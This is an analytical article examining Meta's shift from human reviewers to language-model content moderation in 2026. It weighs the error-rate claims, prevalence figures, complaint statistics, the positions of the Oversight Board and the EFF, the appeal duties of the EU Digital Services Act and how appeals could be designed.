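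More employees spoke anonymously to the Guardian, which published their accounts on 25 November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one who called the situation "really a mess" and described trying to contact teams that turned out no longer to exist. Some of the remaining teams had shrunk to half their former size. (Retellings of the story disagree about whether others had lost one third of their staff or two thirds.)

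The employees said that the models misunderstood context, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that mistakes had become harder to correct, and that even a user who knew somebody at Meta might not reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. Infobae (2026) also reports the complaint that each fault now affects more users because the models act much faster than people.

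These accounts are limited evidence, because employees who are losing colleagues have reason to dislike the change, people who handle complaints mostly see failures, and none of the employees quoted gives an error rate. But staff can see things that outsiders can't, such as whether a team that used to correct mistakes still exists.

Meta replied that it applies the same rules to everyone, that claims of political bias were baseless, and that users could appeal. Its main evidence came from its latest tests, in which the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more real violations.

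### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

If Meta's figures are accurate, its models are modestly better than human reviewers. Suppose reviewers find 700 of 1,000 violations and wrongly remove 78 permitted posts. A model that finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer wrong removals would find 770 violations and wrongly remove 68 posts. Recall would rise from 70% to 77%, and precision from 90% to about 92%.

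That calculation assumes that a "mistake" is a wrong removal and that both sides judged the same posts. Meta may have counted missed violations as mistakes too, or compared the share of removals that were wrong. As Infobae points out, the published accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and nobody outside the company has verified the results.

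The figures also don't include the number of decisions. If the error rate falls by 13% but the system makes 20% more decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by about 4% (0.87 × 1.2 = 1.044). So employees who saw more wrong removals and a company that measured a lower error rate could both be right.

An average can hide groups for whom the change made moderation worse. Suppose reviewers make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions in every language. The model makes 8 per 100 in the languages of nine tenths of the posts, and 15 per 100 in all the others:

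average mistakes = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.7 per 100

This is exactly 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers make, yet users of less common languages see 50% more mistakes than before. Meta's own condition should rule this out, because it requires better results in all tests. Results for each language and type of violation would show whether Meta has met that condition, which an average improvement cannot do. They would also answer the employees' complaint about languages other than English.

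Meta's results for individual problems suggest that the improvement is uneven. In the March test on sexual solicitation, the mistake rate fell by more than 60%. If solicitation made up a fifth of the mistakes behind the 13% average reduction, and the model cut those by 60% too, all other mistakes would have fallen by only about 1%.

The figures date from at least June, when the Financial Times reported them. In November, Meta gave the same two numbers and said they came from its "latest tests". Repeated tests may have produced the same result, but that would be a notable coincidence after a change of model and five more months of rollout.

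### What a model learns from past decisions

A model trained on human decisions can outperform the people who made them. Reviewers get tired, misread posts and click the wrong button. These slips differ from one reviewer to the next, so a model trained on thousands of decisions will mostly learn the usual verdict. But if reviewers consistently misunderstand something, the model will learn their mistake.

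The model could achieve the improvement Meta claims even if most of its mistakes were ones human reviewers would also make. Suppose reviewers make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions, of which 7 come from a misunderstanding they all share and 3 are slips. The model repeats all 7 shared mistakes and makes 1.7 slips of its own. Its total of 8.7 is again 13% lower, but reviewers would also make about four fifths of those mistakes. If users appealed against all of the model's mistaken decisions, a reviewer who looked at them again could be expected to correct fewer than one in five.

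Meta's test may miss the shared mistakes because it compares the models with its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers have the same misunderstanding, the test counts the 7 shared mistakes as correct decisions. It then records 3 mistakes for the ordinary reviewers and 1.7 for the model, so the model appears to have eliminated 43% of the errors when it has actually eliminated 13%.

According to heise online, the training material included reviewers' decisions on appeals. These should be better than first decisions because a reviewer has looked at the post a second time. But many people whose posts Meta wrongly removes never appeal, perhaps because they don't know how or don't expect an answer. If these people come mostly from particular countries or communities, the training material will contain fewer corrections of the mistakes that affect them.

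This could matter for Palestinian users, among others. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a study by 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, and a researcher at Utrecht University. They examined 3,520 complaints from 2021 to 2025 about removed posts, suspended accounts and similar restrictions, and could identify a policy violation in only 32.5% of the cases. Where Meta gave a reason, it cited its policy on dangerous organisations in 57.2% of cases, and in 71.1% of those involving journalists. 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals for the users, and Meta left nearly half unanswered.

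The study can't be used to estimate Meta's error rate for Palestinian content, because it covers only cases that people brought to a group campaigning on the issue. Most of the cases also predate the advanced language models, so they mainly concern the older mixture of classifiers and human reviewers. They are relevant to the training problem because if Meta's records treat a removal as correct when nobody answered the appeal, a model trained on those records will learn to remove similar posts.

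Training on past decisions could also lead the model to keep enforcing rules that Meta dropped when it changed some of its speech policies in January 2025. Putting the current policy in the prompt should reduce this risk, but may not remove it where the policy is vague and the model has learned from thousands of old examples.

### Does less harmful content get through?

Meta measures missed violations by their prevalence, which it counts in views rather than posts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, when language models were taking over more of the reviewing. Prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was around 91% on Facebook, almost unchanged since the third quarter of 2025. On Instagram it was around 92%, up from at least 87% in that quarter.

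Meta credits language models with one drop in prevalence, that of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. It fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, or about three fewer views in every 10,000. Meta attributes a rise of 0.05 percentage points in violent and graphic content on both platforms to world events.

Over a longer period, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook has roughly tripled, and Meta's explanation for the changes has varied:

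| Quarter | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
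| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Part of the tripling in measured violence came from the way reviewers labelled the samples, so it does not show that users saw three times as much violence. The same problem makes the fall in nudity harder to interpret. On Instagram, measured nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures. A change in labelling alone had therefore moved the figure by about as much as the fall that Meta now credits to language models.

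In March 2026 Meta also said that it was using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. If one model removes posts and a similar model counts the violations that remain, the second may miss the same violations as the first. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views show forbidden nudity, and a model removes the posts responsible for 3 of them. A careful human count would find the other 7 and put prevalence at 0.07%. A model that missed half of those 7 would put it at 0.035%, and the removals would seem to have reduced prevalence by more than twice as much as they did.

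Part of the reported fall on Facebook may come from such a change in measurement. Meta's explanation is also plausible, and its models may well have found posts that earlier systems missed. Meta could separate the two effects by having people label a random sample of posts from each quarter under the same instructions, without seeing the model's labels.

### Complaints counted from outside

Outside groups have tried to measure both kinds of mistake. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how Instagram responds to reports of hateful and extremist content. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), its researchers reported 150 accounts and 103 posts through Instagram's ordinary user reporting system. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, about 7% of the total.

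This doesn't measure recall, because the ADL chose the items and some may be permitted under the looser rules that Meta adopted in 2025. In 20 cases, Instagram replied that it didn't have the capacity to review the report. That can support either side of the argument about automation, since more reviewers would have helped, and so would a model that could at least read every report.

Wrong removals have drawn more attention, partly because of figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship affecting work on gender, health and justice. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the group recorded 210 account removals and severe restrictions in 2025, up from 81 in 2024. Many of the accounts belonged to abortion advice services and queer organisations. Meta denied that there was a growing trend of censorship.

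Several news reports in November 2026 stated that the group had recorded 657 takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first six months of that year. Infobae, citing Tech Times's description of the group's report, gives 657 as the total for all platforms across 44 countries, with 514 of them (78%) on Meta's platforms. The correct figure for Meta is probably 514, because this breakdown explains where both numbers came from and how a reporter could have confused them.

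Even after the correction, the increase is large. The group recorded about 18 incidents a month on Meta's platforms in 2025 and about 86 a month in early 2026, nearly five times as many. Using 657 by mistake would make the increase more than sixfold.

Neither number shows that AI caused the increase. The incidents are restrictions that people reported to one group, and some may have been correct under Meta's rules. The count would also rise if more people had heard of the group, or if it had begun to track more kinds of account. A wave of takedowns that began in October 2025 affected more than 50 organisations, which means many potential complainants had recently learned where to report a problem.

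Complaints to other bodies have also risen, but the increase is just as hard to interpret. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 from people and organisations in the European Union seeking independent review of social media decisions. The centre received nine times as many eligible cases in the last month of that period as in the first. But it was still new, and it handles disputes about several platforms, including some run by companies that have made no change comparable to Meta's.

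Repro Uncensored's figures on appeals are more relevant to the employees' complaint that users can't reach anyone. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 have a documented response, and it isn't known whether people or models wrote those responses. Some responses may not have been recorded, so the true share could be higher than a third. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews some of Meta's decisions, has separately asked for human review of difficult appeals.

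To find out whether language models cause more wrongful takedowns than human reviewers did, an outside researcher would need a random sample of Meta's decisions, with a record of who or what made each one. People who took no part in the original decisions could then judge the posts again. Complaints can't replace such a sample, because users usually can't tell whether a person read the post before it was removed.

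## The argument for AI moderators and the checks on them

Besides pointing to error rates, supporters of replacing human reviewers with AI make four main claims: social networks carry more posts than people can review, the work harms the people who do it, models apply rules more consistently, and models can read more languages. A platform could accept one of these claims without the others. For example, it might use models to scan posts because of the volume and still have people decide every appeal.

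### More posts than people can read

When an online platform restricts a post or an account in the European Union, it generally has to give the user a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million statements from eight large social networks in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. At 30 seconds per restriction, the work would take about 3,600 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The true number would be higher, because reviewers would also have to read suspicious posts that turned out to be permitted.

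Having people read everything would be far harder. Meta counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content per quarter. Reviewing 200 billion of them in a quarter, at ten seconds each, would take more than 750,000 people working every day.

The volume is therefore a good reason to have software scan posts, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision, especially on appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, or about 226,000 a day. If each appeal took five minutes to read, about 2,400 people could read a day's appeals. More users would probably appeal if they knew a person would read their case, but even three times as many appeals would need only about 7,000 people across all the platforms in the EU.

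### What the work does to reviewers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, criticises automated moderation but accepts that it could relieve human moderators. In EFF's two-part series *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) call this the main benefit. They write that moderators look at horrific material, often for little pay, with "devastating mental health consequences". Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* reports that the contractor Sama left the content moderation business after another contractor, Cognizant, had done so, and that nobody has a good answer to the workers' suffering.

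These accounts make the harm credible but do not measure it. Low pay or strict targets could cause some of the distress, and automation would not help with either. To separate the causes, researchers would have to follow moderators over time and compare those who see a lot of disturbing material with colleagues who do similar work but see little of it. A platform would need such results to decide how much exposure is safe.

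Automation also moves some of the harm to the people who train the models. York and McSherry point out that these workers face similar conditions, because somebody has to label the disturbing examples. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) adds that many of them now seem likely to lose their jobs to the models they helped train.

Reviewers who keep their jobs may be worse off. Suppose ten reviewers each read 400 posts a day, of which 20 are disturbing. A model takes over 3,200 harmless posts, and the company keeps two reviewers for the remaining 800. Each of them now sees 100 disturbing posts a day instead of 20. If the model instead removed 160 of the 200 disturbing posts without anyone looking at them, the whole team would see only 40. The benefit to reviewers therefore depends on which posts the model takes over, and the posts that are easiest for a model to handle may not be the most harmful to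 look at.

Having people review appeals also limits the benefit. If a model bans someone for sharing images of child abuse and the user appeals, a person has to look at the images to check the decision.

### Consistent verdicts, right or wrong

Human reviewers often disagree. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) warns that Meta's broad criteria for banning dangerous accounts could lead to different outcomes depending on who reviews the case. One model applying one policy should at least treat identical posts alike, although small changes in the policy's wording can change the model's decisions.

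But consistency only helps if the verdict is right. Suppose 1,000 clinics share the same poster about checking for breast cancer. Reviewers who each err independently 10% of the time would remove about 100 copies. A model with a lower overall error rate might leave every copy up or remove all 1,000. Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all'intelligenza artificiale* reports the same concern among Meta's staff.

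Mistakes that vary between reviewers are also easier to notice and correct. A clinic whose poster was removed could point to the 900 copies that stayed up, and a second reviewer would probably restore it. If a model removed every copy, the clinic would have no such comparison to make, and asking the model again would probably give the same answer.

Consistency becomes an advantage again once somebody finds the mistake. An engineer can add an exception for medical posters and have the model recheck all 1,000 removals, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of reviewers. A platform that wants the benefits of consistency therefore needs good ways to find errors, including by hearing from the people affected.

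### Languages that a model can read

A model can read languages for which a platform employs few or no reviewers. In those languages, the alternative to a mediocre model may be no review at all, which is a reason to let the model flag posts for attention but not necessarily to let it delete them.

York and McSherry cite the Meta documents that Frances Haugen leaked. Systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time", while the company's systems also missed much hate speech. The 77% presumably refers to the share of deleted posts that were nonviolent, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have left few on the platform. On that reading, precision was only 23%.

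The figure describes systems that are several years old, so it is poor evidence about current language models. Poor training labels are a more lasting problem. York and McSherry cite a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, which found inconsistent, biased and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Companies had hired too few annotators who spoke the languages, and the languages had changed.

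Bad labels also make it harder to detect bad moderation. If annotators who barely know a dialect mark a harmless idiom as a threat, a model that learns to remove posts containing it will score well against their labels. A useful test would need fluent speakers to judge a new sample of posts in each language.

### Context and reasons

The same video of an attack can be propaganda or evidence of a war crime, depending on who posts it and why. York and McSherry refer to EFF's 2019 work with Witness and Syrian Archive on how automated removal of extremist content affects human rights documentation. They also quote a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing.

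That research predates moderation by language models, which can take more context into account. But a model can only use the context it receives. If a platform gives it a post without the surrounding conversation or the account's history, the model may be unable to recognise a joke between friends. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, says that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

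Users often do not know why a platform has punished them. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, describe how powerless people feel when they face "opaque, unexplained enforcement decisions". A language model could help by writing a reason for each removal, but the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

Such a reason can still help the user. If the notice says "you approved of a threat", the user can reply that the post condemned it, however the model reached its verdict. An invented reason is a much bigger problem for someone investigating whether the model treats certain groups unfairly, because it may hide the pattern. That investigator would do better to change one detail of a post, such as the dialect or the name of a group, and see whether the verdict changes.

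Replacing models with people would not make every decision explainable either, because nobody can give a user a clear explanation when the published rules contradict each other. The Oversight Board found that one of Meta's public pages said users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes (recorded violations), while another said ten strikes.

### What the Oversight Board asks for

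The co-chairs' statement, published shortly after Meta's March 2026 announcement, is favourable, provided the new systems meet Meta's goals. Aswad and colleagues expect fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, moderation at a scale that people cannot manage, relief for reviewers and better moderation in languages with little training data.

They also warn of bias, invented content and failure to keep up with fast-moving crises. They are concerned about language models effectively deciding what people may say without human rights at the centre of those decisions. They want Meta to collect more data on how the systems perform, publish the findings and accept independent oversight during the change. They also want companies to explain how they align their models with human rights standards, regularly audit actual performance and use people's corrections to retrain the models. They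 want Meta in particular to publish its tests and its attempts to make the systems fail, with results for different cultures and conflict zones.

Publishing results by region would show whether Meta's later claim of 13% fewer mistakes holds everywhere. But the Board's statement sets no minimum accuracy or deadline, and the Board does not ask Meta to wait for the results before expanding the system. The Board also offers to carry out the independent assessment itself. It has relevant experience, but also an interest in the work.

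The Board's June 2026 decision concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and other posts insulted her, used an anti-gay slur against politicians and showed a sexual act. The Board agreed with Meta that the threats justified a permanent ban, but criticised it for not reviewing them promptly. The journalist had to complain to people she knew at the company, and Meta then reviewed the case twice before it identified the threats on the second review.

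This case partly supports the argument for AI moderation. A model that scanned every post might have detected a bullseye over a face within minutes, without the journalist having to know anybody at Meta. A person could then have decided whether to ban the account.

The case also drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who had lost their own accounts. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child abuse material. Others said that they had lost their accounts after a hack, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. These complaints cannot show how common such mistakes are, and the very quick rejections suggest automation but do not prove it.

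The Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms, and explained that they are not formal recommendations because the case is a pilot:

- A platform should tell users which rule they broke, in a language they understand, and what part automation or a government request played in the decision.
- Users should keep access to the reasons and to the appeal system after a ban.
- They should be able to explain in writing why the decision is wrong, and perhaps choose a label such as "it's satire".
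- Human review should have priority in borderline cases, especially when a single violation can lead to a ban.
- Platforms should publish the number of banned accounts by rule, region and language.

The suggested statistics leave out how many banned accounts the platform later restored. Without that number, outsiders could see that bans had doubled in a country but not whether Meta had admitted any mistakes there. Board member McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons and many without explanation. People could not review every ban at that scale, so the quality of appeals matters more.

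### What the EFF asks for

In 2020, a month into the coronavirus pandemic, platforms were rushing to adopt automated moderation, and EFF argued that it should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In July 2026, York and McSherry accept that it has become permanent. They ask under what conditions companies should use it, and they do not think the public should simply trust the platforms.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the United States Senate that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. This figure is the share of removed posts that AI found first, not a measure of its accuracy. If Facebook removed 1,000 posts and AI had found 990 of them first, the figure would be 99% even if another 5,000 terrorist posts stayed up and half of the removals were wrong.

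York and McSherry's second post makes eight recommendations, six of them mainly for companies. Automated tools should help moderators instead of replacing them, for example by ranking posts for human review. Companies should disclose when and how they use automation and regularly publish assessments of its effect on human rights. They should also audit it for bias, paying particular attention to smaller languages, vulnerable communities and conflict zones, and hold outside suppliers to the same standards. Users should be able to appeal and add context, and people should decide those appeals promptly.

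The two remaining recommendations are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation, openly or in effect, and should not dictate technical and design choices in order to favour or suppress particular speech. A law giving platforms one hour to remove any illegal post would probably require automation in effect, because no team of people could reliably meet the deadline.

York and McSherry also endorse the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards. The principles allow a company to remove posts or suspend accounts automatically only when it has "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. The weakness of this standard, as with Meta's promise to automate only after better test results, is that the company decides what counts as good enough. This makes outside audits and human appeals more important.

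### What European law requires

Much of what the Oversight Board and EFF request is already law in the EU. The Council of the European Union's text of the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out four duties that bear directly on AI moderators:

| Article | What the platform must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools | How to calculate them |
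| 17 | Give the user reasons for a restriction, and disclose any use of automation | How detailed the reasons must be |
| 20 | Hear complaints free of charge, with qualified staff supervising, and never decide them by automated means alone | How much of the work a person must do |
| 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified outside body | Whether to comply with its decision |

The law allows a model to make the first decision alone if the platform discloses this. A person must be involved only if the user complains.

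Article 15 does not define accuracy, which can look high even for a tool that never removes anything. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, 2023) proposes one way to measure it and discusses the need for legal clarification. The common reporting format, which platforms first used for the second half of 2025, removes some of the ambiguity. According to Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*, the format includes indicators of precision and recall for automated detection. But recall is only as reliable as the search for missed violations, and the platform still chooses and labels the sample.

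The largest platforms must publish these reports twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues compared the first round with the public database and found problems at all eight social networks. The law requires platforms to submit statements of reasons "without undue delay", but X typically submitted its statements 31 days after a decision, and TikTok took about 18 days. Snapchat and LinkedIn generally submitted theirs the same day.

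It isn't clear how many decisions are automated. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues cite found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own reports, but described their actions in the database as not fully automated. The platforms may have counted differently. If a model selects a post and a reviewer confirms the removal with one click, a platform might count the decision as automated in one report and as human in another. Trujillo and colleagues still found contradictions between the two sources after the EU introduced its common format, so any single figure for the automated share should be treated with caution.

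The database cannot show whether decisions were right, either. Its entries contain no personal data and cannot be linked to a particular post. A researcher can learn that a platform removed a post as hate speech but cannot read the post.

### One removed post, step by step

Suppose a reporter receives a threat and posts a screenshot of it to warn colleagues, but the platform's model misclassifies the post as a threat and removes it.

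Under Article 17, the platform must tell the user about the removal by the time it takes effect. The notice must state which rule the user supposedly broke, the facts behind the decision and how to challenge it. It must also disclose that automated tools both found the post and made the decision.

She then has at least six months to complain to the platform online. She writes that she was quoting a threat against herself. If her complaint gives the platform sufficient grounds to conclude that the post broke no rule, the platform must restore it without undue delay. A person who reads her explanation next to the screenshot should be able to decide this case easily.

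But the reviewer might only glance at the model's verdict before confirming it. Article 20 requires the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", but does not say how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read. The platform then has to send the user who complained a reasoned decision and tell them about outside dispute settlement.

She can choose any certified body for this, and she did not have to complain to the platform first. PrivacyTools' *Digital Services Act* lists six such bodies as of May 2025, three of which serve the whole EU. Each body must be financially independent of the platforms, and its members' pay must not depend on how cases are decided. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses.

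The platform does not have to follow the decision. If it refuses to restore the post, she would have to go to court, which she could have done at any stage. Platforms must report what share of these outside decisions they carry out, so the reports should show whether a platform regularly ignores them. Even a successful case may take too long to help her, since a warning about a current threat is much less useful three months later.

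### Fifty million reversals

According to the European Commission, platforms reversed almost 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Neither percentage is an error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Among the appealed posts, careful reviewers restore 80% of those wrongly removed and 5% of the others. The table shows what happens if an easier appeal form attracts more users whose posts did break the rules, or if the platform replaces the reviewers with a model that repeats most of the original mistakes.

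| | Wrongly removed posts appealed | Correctly removed posts appealed | Removals reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 200 | 180 | 169 | 44% |
| Careful reviewers, easier form | 200 | 900 | 205 | 19% |
| Model that repeats the mistakes | 200 | 180 | 20 | 5% |

The original decisions have a 10% error rate in every row. A platform could cite the 5% reversal rate as evidence of accurate moderation when it results from a bad appeal system. A high reversal rate is also ambiguous, since it could mean careless moderation or an appeal system that is good at finding mistakes.

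The 50 million reversals would be about 2% of all decisions if platforms had restricted posts and accounts for two years at the rate Trujillo and colleagues counted in late 2025, which comes to about 2.5 billion decisions. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures cover different periods and sets of platforms. The share of wrong decisions is probably higher than the share reversed, because many people never appeal and some appeals against wrongful removals fail.

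The disputes reviewed by outside bodies are even less typical. If appeals were spread evenly over the two years, platforms handled about 41 million in six months, or roughly 23,000 for every dispute the outside bodies reviewed. The people who took their disputes to these bodies were probably unusually determined or had unusually strong cases. Their 52% success rate still shows that the platforms' internal reviews leave mistakes uncorrected, at least in the judgment of an independent body.

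Estimating the error rate itself would take a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

### Whether a second model may hear the appeal

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with almost a million followers. Dotekomanie's *Meta čelí kritice. AI údajně maže účty bez možnosti odvolání* (2026) reports that Meta told her in March 2026 that it had deleted her Facebook and Instagram accounts for breaking its rules on fraud. Her appeal failed, and Meta told her no further review was possible. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition calling for greater transparency and the chance of human review in such cases. Meta says people still make its most important decisions.

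Under the DSA, a model may help decide a complaint like hers but cannot decide it alone. EFF wants a person to decide every appeal. The Oversight Board wants platforms to use advances in AI to make reviews more accurate and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. But it says an appeal is not effective if the platform puts the same information through the same automated process and expects a different result.

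The easiest improvement is to give the model new information. The model that removed the reporter's screenshot might restore it if given her explanation. But someone who did threaten a colleague can also claim to have been quoting, so a platform would have to test the model on both honest and false explanations to check that it doesn't accept them all.

The reviewing model also needs to make different mistakes from the first model, or it will uphold most of the wrongful removals. The platform therefore has to test it on removals that people have already judged wrong.

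Even a model from another company may make the same mistakes as the first. Meta has used both Google's Gemini and its own Muse Spark for moderation, so it could compare how often each would uphold the other's wrongful removals. The reviewing model should not be given the first model's verdict, nor should it be trained on that model's decisions or on old removals that count as correct only because nobody answered the appeal.

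Human review needs similar precautions. A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first and has only a few seconds per case may do little more than confirm it. The platform could hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided, and include some appeals whose correct outcome it already knows. If reviewers uphold most of the model's known mistakes, they are not effectively supervising it.

Even two different models would follow the company's interpretation of its rules. That interpretation matters because, according to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal. If Meta's instructions treat any picture of an armed group as support for it, a second model with the same instructions will uphold the removal of a news photograph of one. An outside body can ask whether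 Meta's published rule forbids the photograph.

A safer arrangement within the company would let the model recommend restoring a post but leave every refusal to a person. If 30 of 100 appeals deserved to succeed and the model recognised 20 of them, people would have to review the other 80 in full. In the EU, qualified staff would also have to supervise the 20 restorations, because Article 20 covers successful complaints too. This would save reviewers only about a fifth of the work, but a person would read every appeal before it was refused.
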